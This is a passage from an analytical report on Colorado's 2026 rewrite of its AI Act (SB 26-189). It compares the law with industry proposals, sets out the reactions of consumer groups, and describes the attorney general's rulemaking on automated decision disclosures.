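| Liability between developer and deployer | No joint and several liability rule | Not stated; in August 2025 its chair opposed liability for both | Divided by relative fault; developers not liable for unintended uses |
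| Small businesses | Some exemptions below 50 employees | Exceptions "subject to further review" | No exemption by size in the official summary |
| Effective date | February 1, 2026, later June 30, 2026 | 2027 | Main duties from January 1, 2027 |

The association got more than it had asked for on risk programs. Champoux, who presented the slides, proposed letting companies satisfy the requirement by following a recognized framework, and the new law removed the requirement. The legislature also ended mandatory self-reporting and restored a chance to fix violations, at least until 2030. The new law leaves discrimination claims to existing law, which resembles a request in a longer draft, the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet and Colorado Chamber of Commerce's *Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted* (2024), to define algorithmic discrimination as a violation of existing anti-discrimination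 laws.

The association did worse on appeals, which it had wanted to replace with reports to the attorney general. Under SB 26-189, people can still ask the company to correct wrong personal data and to have a human review and reconsider the decision. The working group had softened the right to human review by requiring it only "to the extent commercially reasonable." The association had also asked the state to clarify or limit the attorney general's power to make rules, but the law requires the attorney general to write rules on what companies must tell people after an adverse decision.

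The change is large for the imaginary delivery company. It must tell applicants that it uses the scoring software. If it rejects someone, it must explain the software's role within 30 days and let the applicant see and correct the data and ask for human review. It must also keep records for three years. Its other duties under the 2024 act are gone. The software maker must still describe the product's intended uses, training data and limits.

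Judged by its 2024 list, the association did very well. The result also went further than the September 2025 opinion piece, which discussed building on the act. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Working Group Proposes Revamping Colorado AI Act* called the framework a "near-total rewrite." It is impossible to judge whether the association also got the revisions it sought in March without knowing what they were.

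### How consumer and civil liberties groups judged the law

Consumer and civil liberties groups disagreed about whether the compromise was good enough. The ACLU of Colorado, the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition and the Community Economic Defense Project testified for it. Adam Fox of the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative, who had sat on the working group, said all sides had made concessions and warned legislators against upsetting the balance. Some of these supporters had negotiated the deal and had reason to defend it.

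Groups outside the talks were often less satisfied. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a national privacy group, stressed in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the bill repealed significant parts of the 2024 act and delayed it again. One supporter quoted in The Center Square's *Colorado governor signs AI, jobs legislation* voted yes because "some regulation is better than none" but thought Coloradans deserved much stronger protection.

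Rodriguez made the most serious criticism of his own bill when he told the committee that it had been "whittled down to no testing, no requirements" and that people would merely be told that an automated decision had occurred. The loss of testing matters because discrimination is hard to see from a single case. A rejected applicant can learn that software scored her and correct a wrong date on her résumé, but she can't see whether the software gives lower scores to women in general. An impact assessment might have found such a pattern before anyone sued.

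Under SB 26-189, developers and deployers can still be liable for such discrimination through the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, as Vivek (2026) explains in *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for legislators. But the new law relies more on the people harmed and the attorney general to discover violations. By the signing, Rodriguez judged the bill more mildly, calling it one "nobody's thrilled with, but everyone can live with," according to Wilson (2026) in *These tech regulation laws passed the Colorado Legislature this year*.

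### The rulemaking in late 2026

The dispute then moved to the attorney general's rules, which will partly determine how the law works in practice. The Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) accepted early comments until July 13 and filed draft rules on August 11. It issued a revised draft on October 6 and held a public hearing on October 26.

Business groups from technology, banking and other industries asked for more time to comply at the hearing, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The revised draft kept the January 1, 2027 start date. Weiser's office offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected that this promise would not bind future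 enforcement decisions. He asked for at least 12 months after the final rules, or else a grace period or staged deadlines.

His objection has some force. Term limits require Weiser to leave office in January 2027, so a successor will do nearly all the enforcing. But companies have known the law's main duties since May, and the 60-day chance to fix violations already gives them some protection.

The U.S. Chamber also wanted a narrower test for when software "materially influences" a decision. That phrase determines which systems the law covers, so a broad rule could undo some of the limits on the law's scope that business had won. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) reported after the hearing that it, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay had pressed for stronger rules.

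The attorney general must adopt the required rules by January 1, 2027, the day the law's main duties begin. I found no comment from the association on the draft rules and no public statement by Morris Saunders on the law since her testimony in May.
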